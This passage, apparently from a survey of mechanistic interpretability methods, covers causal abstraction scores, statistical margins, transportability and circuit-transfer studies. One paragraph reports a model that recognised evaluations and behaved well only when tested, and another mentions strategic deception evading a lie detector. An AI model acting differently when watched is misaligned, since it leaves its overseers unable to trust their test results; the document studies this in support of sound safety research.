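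The interpretation reliably predicts the output when X1 and X2 are equal, as its condition requires. But it is wrong about which input the network uses, so changing X2 alone would not change the output as the interpretation implies. In a toy network, running (1, 0) exposes the error. The error is harder to find in a language model, where two features may occur together in all natural text and nobody may think to separate them.

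### Do linear alignments solve the problem?

Restricting alignments to linear maps is the most direct answer to the theorem, because a rotation can't store an arbitrary lookup table. Sutter and colleagues trained a network to use one method, and linear alignments distinguished that method from its rival. On IOI, the largest model's linear IIA also rose roughly in step with its ability to do the task.

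Linear alignments may miss variables that the network doesn't encode linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that language models represent the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix. They recommend linear alignments when there is evidence that the network encodes the relevant variables linearly, but an IIA score isn't such evidence if the method that produced it already assumed linearity.

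Linear alignments can also support false accounts. In the adding network with 10x in L2, the combination L1 − 0.1 × L2 + L3 equals z − x + x + y, or y + z, which is the rival's variable, S2. If we use DAS to swap S2 from [4, 5, 6] into [1, 3, 5] along this direction, the output rises from 9 to 11.985, which rounds to the rival's prediction of 12. The rounded output also matches the rival's prediction for every other pair of inputs. Both S1 and S2 therefore have an IIA of 100%, although the network never uses the copy of x in L2 that makes S2's score possible. The illusion with N1 and N2 also needed only a rotation.

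### Can researchers trade accuracy against complexity?

Researchers could allow non-linear alignments but prefer simpler ones, and report how complex an alignment each score required. This would have revealed a difference between the random and trained Pythia models. The random 410-million-parameter model needed a complex alignment to reach a nearly perfect IIA, while later in training, alignments with one or two layers were enough.

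Researchers have no agreed way to weigh an alignment's accuracy against its complexity. A linear alignment with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 90% might be better or worse evidence than a two-layer alignment with 100%. Researchers had the same argument about probes, since a powerful enough probe can learn a task itself instead of revealing what information the network encodes. They proposed limiting how much a probe can memorise, plotting its accuracy against its complexity, or measuring the length of the shortest description that includes both the probe and its errors. Sutter and colleagues say that researchers never settled this debate, and they recommend deciding case by case.

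A preference for simplicity also assumes that the network's encoding is simple. If a network stores a variable in a complicated way, the correct alignment will be penalized, and a simpler but false account could score higher.

### Would a random network get the same score?

Méloux and colleagues take the title of their paper from a 2009 experiment in which researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it pictures of people in social situations. Standard analyses found apparently meaningful activity because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for the large number of comparisons. The equivalent check in interpretability is to apply the interpretation method being tested to networks with random weights.

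Researchers first score their interpretation of the trained network. They then randomise the network B times, repeat the whole search each time and calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1).

A small p means that random networks rarely do as well as the trained one. Suppose we computed p for the eight-layer alignments for IOI, using 20 random networks that all reached 100%. A trained network with a perfect score would have p = 21/21 = 1, so its score would be no evidence that it had learned the proposed variable. If we used a linear alignment instead and none of the 20 matched the trained network's score, p would be 1/21, or about 0.048.

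Méloux and colleagues tried the test only on probes. Probes for whether a film review was positive or negative did much better than guessing on every layer of BERT, but no layer was significantly better than its random counterparts. With probes for parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only the middle layers were significantly better than their random counterparts.

The result depends on what researchers randomise. In an experiment on the locations of places, Méloux and colleagues left the input word vectors unchanged and randomised only the later layers. This tests what the later layers add to the information already in those vectors. Randomising everything would test whether training had produced the information at all.

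Méloux and colleagues call passing such a test "a very low bar". It can show that a score depends on something the network learned, but not that the interpretation describes it correctly. In the task with three pairs, the wrong high-level model's linear IIA of 75% might easily beat the scores from random networks, because the model shares much of its logic with the right one. The test also can't distinguish between two circuits that both work in the trained model, or between X1 and X2 when they are always equal. To do that, researchers need an intervention or input for which the rival interpretations predict different results.

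## What would justify applying an interpretation to new inputs?

New inputs can differ in several ways from the inputs used to build an interpretation, and good evidence for applying it to one kind of new input may give no support for applying it to another. Suppose researchers used sentences from a few templates to build an interpretation of the task with Mary and John.

| What is new | Example | Evidence that would justify using the interpretation |
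|---|---|---|
| The sample | Another sentence from the same templates | A score on held-out sentences, with a margin of error |
| The pairing | A new combination of base and source sentences | A score on pairs drawn by a stated rule from held-out sentences |
| The wording or length | The same events told in three sentences instead of one | Tests on each type of change, and signs that the same activations still carry the variables |
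| The domain | A witness statement in a court transcript | The same tests in the new domain, or knowledge of what differs inside the model |
| An attempt to break the interpretation | A sentence that someone found by looking for failures | A thorough search that finds no failures, or a proof that there are none |

Statistics can justify applying an interpretation to new samples and new pairs drawn from the same distribution. If the wording, length or domain of the inputs changes, we also need some reason to think that the network handles the old and new inputs in the same way.

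### Fresh samples and fresh pairs

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats a score such as IIA as an estimate, much like the result of an opinion poll. The true value is the average over all inputs from some source and all the interventions that a stated rule could produce. Researchers measure it on a sample. For scores between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality limits the error. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average of n independent tests lies within

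√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of the true value.

Suppose an interpretation has an IIA of 0.95 on 500 independent pairs. For 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of √(3.69 / 1,000), or about 6.1 percentage points, so the true IIA could be as low as 88.9%. Halving the margin takes four times as many pairs, and a margin of one point takes about 18,400. Hoeffding margins are conservative because the inequality assumes nothing about how the scores vary. When each swap either succeeds or fails, an exact binomial calculation gives a narrower range, here about 93% to 97%.

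These 500 pairs require 1,000 inputs. A researcher with only 500 inputs can make 250 pairs that have no input in common, which gives a margin of about 8.6 points. The researcher can safely average over all 249,500 ordered pairs of those inputs instead, but the margin that Hoeffding's inequality guarantees is still 8.6 points. Putting 249,500 into the formula would give a margin of less than 0.3 points, but the formula assumes that the pairs are independent, and pairs that share an input are not. If the network handles one sentence oddly, all 499 swaps that use it as a source may fail together. In the extreme case, where a swap fails exactly when its source is an odd sentence, the score over all 249,500 pairs depends only on how many of the 500 sentences are odd.

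The formula also assumes that researchers chose the interpretation before seeing the test pairs. If 1,000 alignments guess independently and are each right half the time, there is a 72% chance that at least one gets 17 or more of 20 pairs right. Researchers who selected that alignment would report a score of at least 85%, but it would score about 50% on new pairs. DAS searches over infinitely many rotations, so researchers can't test an alignment on the pairs they used to fit it. They should split the inputs into fitting and test sets before pairing them, or the same sentence may end up in both. Even then, a good score on held-out pairs doesn't show that an interpretation is true, since some alignments of random networks also hold on test data.

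Other common habits widen the margin. If researchers try 20 alignments on the same 500 test pairs and report the best, a standard correction raises the margin from 6.1 points to 8.2. If they check the score after every pair and stop when they like the result, Asiaee's simplest correction gives a margin of 12.9 points at 500 pairs. A more elaborate correction that accounts for how much the scores vary needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests in Asiaee's experiments.

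None of these margins accounts for the role of chance in finding the interpretation. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) points out that the circuit researchers find depends on which prompts they happened to sample, and that they seldom report how much it would change with a different sample.

The rule for choosing interventions can matter as much as the inputs. Asiaee simplified a network that recognises handwritten digits by keeping 256 of the 512 neurons in one layer, then applied matching swaps to both networks. With images from the same source, the two networks agreed 99.0% of the time when each of the 256 neurons had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 68.9% of the time when the chance was 50%.

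Researchers also define IIA in different ways. Li and colleagues count a pair as a success only if the swap works for every high-level variable. By that definition, the adding network that splits z between two neurons scores 10% instead of the average of 55%.

### Why doesn't the margin cover distribution shift?

Hoeffding's inequality applies only to the distribution that researchers sampled. In the faulty adding network, L3 holds x + y up to 9 and L2 holds any excess. If x + y never exceeds 9 in the tests, every swap of S1 at L3 succeeds, so 10,000 independent pairs give an IIA of 100% with a margin of only 1.4 points. But the IIA over all 1,000 possible inputs is 33.1%, because a swap succeeds only when the base and the source have the same excess.

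A guarantee can extend to a new source if we know how much it differs from the old one. If 90% of the new inputs still come from the old source, then 81% of random pairs contain two inputs from the old source. If the true IIA on those pairs is 95%, the overall IIA must be at least about 77%, even if every other swap fails. But we can't learn the 90% figure from tests on the old source. Bounds on percentiles of the score, which describe the worse cases as well as the average, have the same limitation.

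Someone trying to break an interpretation searches for failures rather than sampling at random. A single failure refutes the claim that the interpretation holds on every input, but doesn't show how common failures are. Asiaee's method lets researchers focus on suspicious interventions and then corrects the score by reweighting the results. If they test one kind of swap five times as often as the original rule would, each result counts one fifth as much, so the weighted average still estimates the original score. That estimate offers little protection against an attacker, who needs only one input that works. A defender would want a determined search that found no failures, or a proof that covers every input in some region.

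### What has to stay the same?

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they use a trial in one city to choose treatments in another. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, call a causal result transportable if we can calculate it for the new population from experiments on the old one and observations of both. The answer must be the same in every causal model that fits our assumptions.

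In one of their examples, researchers run a trial in Los Angeles and want to apply the results to New York, where people are older. If the treatment has the same effect on people of the same age in both cities, the right calculation is

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z).

Here z is an age group, do(x) means giving everyone treatment x, y is the outcome, and the star marks New York. Suppose the treatment helps 80% of younger people and 40% of older people. If three quarters of people in Los Angeles are younger but only half of New Yorkers are, the treatment helps 70% of people in Los Angeles and 60% of people in New York.

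Now suppose the researchers have no record of age and know only people's language proficiency, which depends on age but doesn't influence the treatment. They find that proficiency differs between the cities. The 70% applies to New York unchanged if the cities have the same mix of ages and New Yorkers learn the language earlier, but not if New Yorkers are older. Researchers need to know which mechanism differs, and they can't find out by collecting more proficiency data, because the data could look the same in both cases.

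Pearl and Bareinboim therefore draw a causal diagram and mark every variable whose mechanism might differ between the populations. They assume that any unmarked variable has the same mechanism in both. If they mark every variable, the experiments in the first city provide no information about the second.

A network's weights, and in that sense its mechanisms, are the same for every input. But an interpretation describes only a few variables, and its rules may hold only while the parts it omits are inactive. In the faulty adding network, the rule for the output holds only while L2 is zero.

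A researcher who understands L2 can transport the result. Since a swap of S1 succeeds only when L2 has the same value in the base and the source, the IIA on any new source is

Σ_k P\*(L2 = k)².

The researcher can calculate the IIA without new swaps by running the network normally on the new inputs and counting how often each value of L2 occurs. For all 1,000 inputs, the squared frequencies add up to 0.55² + 0.09² + 0.08² + … + 0.01² = 0.331, which is the correct IIA. A researcher who doesn't know what L2 does cannot write down this formula and cannot learn what L2 does from the discovery set, because L2 is always zero there.

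Many of a language model's components may be inactive on a narrow set of prompts. Researchers can check whether components outside the interpretation become active on new inputs. If such components become active, researchers have good reason to test the interpretation again, but it may still hold, since those components may have no effect on the behaviour in question. The interpretation may also fail when no new components become active, because components that were already active may combine in new ways.

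Medical researchers often can't repeat a trial in a second city, but interpretability researchers can usually repeat their experiments on any new inputs they have. In interpretability, transportability therefore matters most for inputs that nobody has seen yet.

*Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (2026) connects this problem to the theory of abstraction. It looks for a single map that matches the old setting to the new one across all their interventions, rather than asking whether one particular result carries over. When there is no exact map, the best approximate one still gives a guaranteed range for each answer. But the method also requires researchers to know which mechanisms differ.

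For an interpretation to apply to new wording or a new domain, the network must also translate the new inputs into the old variables. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes a hypothetical child who can tell whether two shapes match, whether two faces match, and whether the two answers agree. If the child has learned a general method, it should also work when arrows replace the faces, provided the child can represent "up" and "down" in a form the method can use. Similarly, a network may represent a variable only on the narrow range of inputs where researchers found it. One way to check is to take the source input from the new kind and the base input from the old kind. If the swap has the predicted effect, the network has represented the variable in a form its later layers can use.

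### Three kinds of causal claim

Joshi and colleagues argue that researchers often can't tell whether a finding will generalise because they haven't said exactly what they are claiming. They use Pearl's hierarchy to distinguish claims about association, intervention and counterfactuals, and illustrate each with a model's refusal of harmful requests.

An association exists if certain activations predict whether the model will refuse. This shows that we can read refusal from the activations, but not that the model uses them to decide. An interventional claim is that changing the activations changes how often the model refuses. Evidence for this supports a conclusion only about the conditions that researchers tested, as in the earlier example of a new jailbreak. A counterfactual claim is that the model would have refused a particular prompt on which a jailbreak succeeded if certain activations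 had been different. Even if this is true, the same change might not work on another prompt.

Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without carefully controlled data, because such claims require a model of what stays fixed when something changes. This seems too pessimistic for claims about specific activations. A network's computation is deterministic once we fix the input and any random choices, so researchers can rerun the same prompt with different activations and see what happens. Claims about what would have happened if the model had recognised a request as harmful are much harder to test, because researchers first need to know which activations represent that recognition.

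After choosing the kind of claim, researchers should specify the estimand, the quantity that would answer their question if they could calculate it exactly. For refusal, this might be the change in the refusal rate when they replace one layer's activations in a stated way, averaged over a stated set of prompts. They then need to ask which hypotheses they can't distinguish with their evidence. Joshi and colleagues call such a group of hypotheses an equivalence class. They compare the problem to telling a magnetised iron filing from an ordinary one. The two look and weigh the same, but a magnet separates them.

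An estimand is identifiable if the evidence leaves only one possible value for it. It can be identifiable even when the evidence doesn't show which hypothesis is true. In the earlier toy network where X1 and X2 are always equal, the evidence can't show which of them controls the output. The output on (1, 1) is still identifiable because both hypotheses predict the same value, but the output on (1, 0) is not.

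How much precision researchers need therefore depends on what they want to do. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering a model, which means pushing its activations in a chosen direction, may require identifying only the group of dimensions that carries a concept. Editing one piece of knowledge may require identifying individual features within that group. Méloux and colleagues attribute many failures of interpretability to a lack of identifiability, and want methods to report the whole class of possible explanations instead of an arbitrary one.

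Joshi and colleagues had a language model classify 186 claims from 50 papers to find out how often published claims go beyond their evidence. Of the 185 claims with valid scores, 53.5% used wording that readers could take as a stronger kind of claim than the method supported. A common example was calling a set of components "the circuit" after showing only that changing them affected the output. The proportion fell to 47.0% when the researchers excused some conventional phrases. Seven language models repeated the classification with only moderate agreement, scoring 0.56 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The study measures how papers word their claims, and Joshi and colleagues warn against treating it as evidence that the findings are unreliable.

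### Is measured usefulness enough?

One objection is that many methods work without any guarantee of identifiability. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain why their team at Google DeepMind has moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team now chooses a proxy task, an objective test on current models that should indicate progress towards a larger goal, and judges methods by their performance on it. Barez and colleagues list this pragmatic approach as one of six research programmes in the field and don't consider any of them best for every purpose.

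Nanda and colleagues' main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. When researchers at Anthropic found a direction in its activations associated with awareness of being tested and subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. Nanda and colleagues emphasise that the researchers achieved this with a very incomplete understanding of the model, but acknowledge that it is hard to check whether such an edit works by suppressing that awareness or through side effects.

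Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task is evidence about other situations only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on the proxy and fail elsewhere. They cite edits to a model's knowledge that failed when someone paraphrased the question, and steering directions that had the wrong strength on unfamiliar prompts. They argue that identifiability would let researchers know which assumption to check and what kind of failure to expect. For example, if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, no method can separate them without further assumptions. We should then expect a supposed sentiment feature to respond to topic as well, and we can look for texts where only one of them changes.

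Nanda and colleagues recognise much of this danger, warning that a lie detector could score perfectly on a benchmark but miss strategic deception if it catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". They advise researchers to keep asking what would happen on a different distribution of inputs.

Sparse autoencoders re-describe a network's activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned set. Nanda and colleagues had expected probes built on these features to generalise better to new kinds of input, but mostly they did not. Both sides cite this result. Nanda and colleagues take it as a reason to test methods on real tasks early, while Joshi and colleagues see a failure of identification, because the training data did not determine which features would keep working.

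The pragmatists have the better evidence about how to discover such failures, since testing on new kinds of input exposed this one. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that their framework can predict failures in advance. But their objection holds for inputs that no one can test beforehand. Anthropic's researchers could measure the effect of their edit on the tests they already had, but to rely on it for tests that nobody had written yet, they would also need evidence that the model would recognise those tests in the same way.

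## Do circuits found on some prompts explain the model on others?

Researchers can test whether a circuit generalises by finding it on one kind of prompt and scoring it on another. An early test on the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small showed that a high score on new prompts can be misleading.

### Right answers where the algorithm should fail

The IOI circuit supposedly finds the answer by eliminating the repeated name, so it should fail when both names appear more than once. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested it on such prompts in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They added either one sentence repeating "Mary", so that both names appear twice, or two, so that "Mary" appears three times and "John" twice. The table shows the logit difference in favor of "Mary" for the full model and the original circuit. Faithfulness here is the circuit's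 logit difference divided by the model's.

| Mentions of "Mary" | Full model | Original circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| 3 | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The full model became less sure of the answer, in line with Wang and colleagues' earlier test, but the circuit hardly changed.

Nainani and colleagues traced this to the way researchers isolate a circuit. The original prompts never repeated "Mary", so the circuit includes paths from the second "John" to the heads that detect repetition, but none from a second "Mary". Because the omitted paths are ablated, the isolated circuit can't detect that "Mary" is repeated, so it suppresses only "John" and gets the right answer. In the full model, several of the same heads attend about equally to both repeated names.

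When the researchers searched for new circuits on the new prompts, they found the same 26 heads. They had to add only 10 connections to the original 110 for the second "Mary", and another 10 for the third. These additions lowered the logit differences to 1.62 and 0.97, much closer to the full model's.

The paper's conclusion that the circuit generalises surprisingly well is true of its heads, which the model reuses on the new prompts. But the original circuit did not explain the model's behaviour on those prompts, since it exaggerated the preference for "Mary" by a factor of up to 2.6.

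### Thirty-two versions of four tasks

Rai and colleagues ran a much larger test on four tasks: IOI, addition, continuing a repeated sequence of names, and entity binding, in which the model reads which object is in which box and then has to say what one box contains. They wrote 32 variants of these tasks by changing the number of people or objects, the wording, the position of the answer, or the labels ("Person X" instead of "Mary"). They tested GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the tasks that each could do reasonably well. They compared only variants that differ in one respect, which gave 136 pairs across the three models.

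For each variant, the researchers found a circuit with about 5% of the model's connections. They measured how well a circuit transfers from variant i to variant j by its shortfall,

Δ(i→j) = f(C_j, D_j) − f(C_i, D_j).

Here f is faithfulness, C_i and C_j are the circuits found on variants i and j, and D_j is the held-out set of test prompts for variant j. The formula compares the transferred circuit, C_i, with the home circuit, C_j, which was found on the same variant as the test prompts.

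A small shortfall could be due to chance in which prompts were tested. To allow for this, the researchers drew two random resamples of a variant's test prompts, scored the home circuit on both and recorded the difference. They repeated this 2,000 times and set the variant's noise floor at the value that only 5% of the differences exceeded. The median floor was 5.6 percentage points. A transfer fails if its shortfall exceeds the larger of the two variants' floors.

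| Task | Both directions transfer | One direction | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Some of the failures were large. In one set of variants, Qwen's prompts listed eight objects and asked about one. On questions about the eighth object, the circuit found on those same questions scored 0.93, while the circuit found on questions about the first object scored 0.27. Circuits transferred better between neighbouring positions.

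The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the best evidence that a single task can involve several mechanisms. The change from names to letters was one of these pairs in all three models. In GPT-2, the circuit for names fell 27 points short on letters, and the circuit for letters fell 13 points short on names. Other failures were slight. One of Qwen's circuits scored 0.92 against the home circuit's 0.98, and it failed because the gap was just over the noise floor of 5.3 points.

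The 86 one-way results are harder to interpret. Rai and colleagues suggest that one variant's mechanism may include the other's, or that the two partly overlap. But a weak circuit can produce the same result. Qwen's circuit for prompts with three objects scored only 0.41 on its own test prompts. It failed to transfer to prompts with two or four to eight objects, although it scored between 0.40 and 0.82 on them, which is about as good as its score on three-object prompts or better. The circuits found on those other prompts all outscored it even on three-object prompts. This circuit accounts for six of the 86 one-way pairs.

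The rule also passes scores that are too high. Qwen's circuit for eight objects scored 1.98 on two-object prompts, nearly twice the full model's effect. The rule counts this as a successful transfer because the home circuit scored 1.11. The original IOI circuit's 2.59 would also pass.

### One circuit for two mechanisms

Rai and colleagues also wanted to know what a search finds when its prompts require different mechanisms. They gave it a discovery set that was half addition and half entity binding, and compared the resulting circuit with circuits found on each task alone. These are the faithfulness scores for Llama:

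| Circuit found on | Score on addition | Score on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The two single-task circuits are almost useless on each other's task, but the mixed circuit does at least as well as both with the same number of connections. Of its connections, 28% are in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. The mixed circuit is therefore mostly a combination of the other two, but its high scores don't show this.

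With a cruder search method, the effect appeared in only seven of nine pairs of tasks. In one of the exceptions, the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding.

A held-out set with the same mixture of prompts would not reveal the problem, because the mixed circuit would do well on it. Researchers can detect the problem by finding a circuit on one kind of prompt alone and testing it on the other, but only if they already suspect that the two kinds differ.

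As a remedy, Rai and colleagues propose grouping the prompts before searching for circuits. They estimate how much each connection contributes to the answer on each prompt, cluster prompts with similar patterns, and find a circuit for each cluster. When they mixed prompts from different tasks, each cluster contained prompts from only one task.

Grouping worked less well within a task. For the seven pairs that had failed in both directions, the groups largely separated the two variants. In four of the seven, different circuits also clearly covered different variants, and a fifth showed a weaker pattern. Random groups produced a division in two of the seven. For the other 129 pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping. The researchers also had to set the number of groups within a task, and they leave open how to assign a new prompt to a group, which is necessary for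 applying the circuits to new inputs.

### Different connections, same behaviour

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) changed much less about their prompts, varying only how common the words were in the model's training data. Each prompt contains five random words followed by a target word, then ten other words, then the same five words again. The model should continue with the target. The words came from one of four frequency bands or, in a control condition, from all of them. The researchers found 75 circuits, using three independent samples for each of the five conditions in each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

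In the largest model, two circuits from different bands shared on average 37% of their combined connections. But two circuits from separate samples of the same band shared only 39%, so most of the difference between bands came from running the search again. The circuits from the same band worked almost equally well on each other's test prompts.

The researchers tested whether the differences between bands mattered by starting with the connections common to all five conditions and adding those found in only one. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on the condition where they had found the extra connections, and by 73.3 points on the others. Adding the same number of random connections raised accuracy by about one point. The connections that looked specialised were therefore useful for both common and rare words.

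The connections common to all five conditions alone recovered 71% of the full circuits' accuracy in the smallest model and only 14% in the largest. The connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% in every model above 70 million parameters. The smallest model was too poor at the task for a stable estimate. Another 75 circuits, for subject-verb agreement, gave similar results.

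The researchers also swapped activations between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, at least 94% of swaps produced the predicted word, and whether the bands matched made almost no difference. But the swaps worked best at late layers, such as the 23rd of 24, where the activations may already contain the answer, so this evidence is weaker than it seems.

### Would the test notice two real mechanisms?

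To check that the test could detect a difference, Makou and colleagues built a positive control, a case in which they knew the mechanisms differed. They trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules, with the first token of each prompt indicating which one to use. Under one rule, the model had to find an earlier occurrence of a token and copy the token that followed it. Under the other, it had to ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a memorised table.

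Seven models learned both rules. Before looking for circuits, the researchers ablated the attention heads in the last three of each model's four layers, and then the MLPs in those layers. In six of the seven models, ablating the heads impaired only copying, and ablating the MLPs impaired only the table rule.

They then ran their usual search on these six models. Circuits for the same rule shared 79% of their connections and transferred almost perfectly between samples. Circuits for different rules shared only 21%, and adding the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. The method can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least when they are as distinct as these. It is less clear whether the method would detect partly separate mechanisms in an ordinary language model.

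The main test also cannot detect differences in position, because its circuits specify connections between components but not the words at which those connections matter. If the model used the same connection for common and rare words but at different places in the prompt, the transfer would still succeed. The fault in the IOI circuit was of this kind, since that circuit detected repetition at one word and not at another.

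### Keeping connections that the search rejected

A transfer score also depends on which signals researchers leave intact. Suppose head A sends its output to heads B, C and D, but the circuit includes only the connection from A to B. An edge-level test keeps the signal from A to B and replaces the signals to C and D. A source-level test keeps all three because A belongs to the circuit.

Makou and colleagues scored the connections common to all five conditions with both an edge-level and a source-level test. In the largest model, these connections had an accuracy of about 12% in the edge-level test and 97% in the source-level test. In the smallest model, the difference was 22 percentage points. A source-level test includes connections that the search had rejected, so it can make an incomplete circuit appear to work on every kind of prompt.

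Describing circuits coarsely can cause a similar problem. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) found circuits for individual prompts from six tasks in five models. When the circuits consisted of whole attention heads and MLPs, the components that recurred in at least half of a task's prompts typically made up 89% of the circuit for any one prompt. This high overlap is a misleading sign of generalisation, because many of the recurring components were MLPs that appeared in the circuits for every task. Ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points more, on average, than ablating another task's.

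Circuits made of individual neurons gave the opposite result. They were specific to their tasks, but the neurons that recurred across prompts typically made up only 4% of the circuit for one prompt. A circuit may therefore transfer well because it captures how the model does the task, or because it contains parts necessary for almost everything the model does.

### How can both studies be right?

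Much of the apparent conflict between the two main studies comes from differences in what they varied. Rai and colleagues changed the number of objects, the position of the answer and the kind of label, all of which might require different processing. Makou and colleagues kept the layout fixed and changed only the words. The studies agree where their tasks are most alike. Continuing a repeated sequence of names is also a copying task, and all nine of its pairs transferred in both directions.

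Both studies ablated the connections outside the circuit, so source-level scoring doesn't explain their disagreement. Rai and colleagues would probably have found fewer failures with a source-level test.

The studies also summarise their results differently. Rai and colleagues count each direction separately, whereas Makou and colleagues rely mainly on averages. In the largest Pythia model, circuits found on rarer words scored 92% on more common words, but those found on more common words scored only 72% on rarer ones. Circuits in this model averaged 88% on the condition they were found on, so Rai and colleagues' rule would probably count the 72% result as a one-way failure.

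Makou and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to circuit size, since circuits for the rarest words contained 3.2% of the model's connections and those for the most common contained 2.5%. This is plausible, because the asymmetry was reversed in four of the five models in the agreement task, where circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger. But size can't explain the failures that Rai and colleagues found, because all the circuits in that study contained about 5% of the connections.

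Structural overlap between two circuits does not reliably predict whether they transfer to each other's prompts. In the largest Pythia model, circuits with 37% overlap transferred well on average. In Qwen, the circuits for the third and eighth objects shared 46% of their connections, yet the third object's circuit fell 54 points short on the eighth object's prompts. Across all 136 pairs, the median overlap was 54% when transfer worked in both directions and 55% when it worked in only one.

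Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found that GPT-2 small's circuits for subject–verb agreement fell into two groups according to the sentence template, with almost no connections common to both. They argue that it may be impossible to find one circuit that covers every wording of a task. Most of their evidence concerns which connections the circuits contain, so it doesn't establish that the two groups work differently. However, they report one case in which a circuit meant to encourage plural verbs encouraged singular ones when applied to another prompt.

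*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) tests transfer more directly, by swapping an agreement circuit's activations between templates. Most swaps worked, and the circuit also handled unfamiliar nouns and verbs. But activations from the simplest template did not transfer well to the others, and adding an adverb before the verb made the circuit fail.

A large failure to transfer is good evidence that a circuit doesn't explain the model's behavior on the new prompts. It is weaker evidence that the model uses a second mechanism on them, because the original search may have found an incomplete circuit. The noise floor that Rai and colleagues used doesn't rule this out, since it accounts for chance in the choice of test prompts but not of the prompts used to find the circuit.

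### How to run a transfer test

A researcher who wants to know whether a circuit transfers from one kind of prompt to another could proceed as follows.

1. **Choose the prompts.** Pick two kinds that differ in one respect, and check that the model does the task well on both. Include some prompts on which the proposed algorithm predicts a particular mistake.
2. **Find several circuits.** Set aside held-out prompts of each kind. Draw at least three discovery samples of each kind from the rest, and find a circuit on each sample, using the same search method and about the same number of connections. Makou and colleagues recommend at least five samples for models with a billion parameters or more.
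3. **Score every circuit on both held-out sets.** Keep only the selected connections, and report the raw logit difference as well as faithfulness, which is unreliable when the full model's own effect is close to zero.
4. **Check the home scores.** If a circuit does badly on the kind of prompt it came from, improve it before testing transfer.
5. **Compare distances from a perfect score.** For a transfer from i to j, calculate |1 − f(C_i, D_j)| − |1 − f(C_j, D_j)|. For Qwen's circuit for eight objects on prompts with two, this gives 0.98 − 0.11 = 0.87, a clear failure. Count a transfer as failed if the result exceeds the variation from both resampling the test prompts and repeating the search.
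6. **Add controls.** Score random circuits with the same size and mix of components, and a circuit from an unrelated task. If either does nearly as well, the transfer shows little about this task. If nothing ever fails, try the procedure on a small model with two known mechanisms.
7. **Report each direction separately, with the size of any loss.** If both directions pass, the circuits are interchangeable on these two kinds of prompt, however few connections they have in common. If only one passes, search again on the prompts where the transfer failed and see which connections the new circuit adds. If neither passes, use a separate circuit for each kind, and test both again before applying them to a third.

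## Do high-level variables and simplified models hold on new inputs?

A circuit can transfer to new prompts even if researchers are wrong about what its parts compute, so claims about the parts' computations need separate tests. To make such claims, researchers often reduce a component's activations to something they can plot or name, then explain the simplified version.

### Simplified stand-ins

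Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues tested this practice in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023). They trained two-layer transformers to continue strings of brackets, with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. After "( [ ] [ ]", for example, the only bracket left to close is the round one. The trained models seem to compute each position's nesting depth in the first layer, then use an attention head in the second layer to search for the latest opening bracket at the current depth.

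The researchers made a simplified stand-in for the model as follows:

1. Run the model on 1,000 training strings and collect the second-layer head's queries and keys, the vectors that determine where it attends. Each has 32 numbers.
2. Use singular value decomposition (SVD) to find the few directions that best reconstruct these vectors.
3. Run the model on new strings, but discard everything in the queries and keys that lies outside those directions.
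4. Check how often the stand-in and the original make the same prediction.

In another version, they replaced each query and key with the centre of the nearest cluster of similar vectors. In a third, they left the queries and keys unchanged but forced the head to put all its attention on the highest-scoring position.

The SVD stand-in, using only four directions, agreed with the original on nearly 100% of new strings whose bracket patterns had appeared in training. On unfamiliar patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the stand-in differed from it considerably. Some of these strings were about as short as the familiar ones, so length alone doesn't explain the gap.

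The original model was about 75% accurate on strings nested more than ten deep. A simplified model with eight directions did badly at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded. Another simplified model, which forced the head's attention onto one position, matched the original on every test except the deeper strings, where it did slightly better. A simplified model can therefore make a network look either less or more capable than it is.

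The SVD stand-ins captured the parity of a depth (odd or even) better than its exact value. An extreme stand-in that keeps only parity shows why this might go unnoticed. After "( [ ] [ ]", the current depth is 1 and the latest opening bracket at an odd depth is the round one, so the stand-in is right. After "( [ { } ]", the current depth is also 1, but the latest opening bracket at an odd depth is the curly one, at depth 3. The stand-in therefore predicts a closing curly bracket, although the curly pair is already closed.

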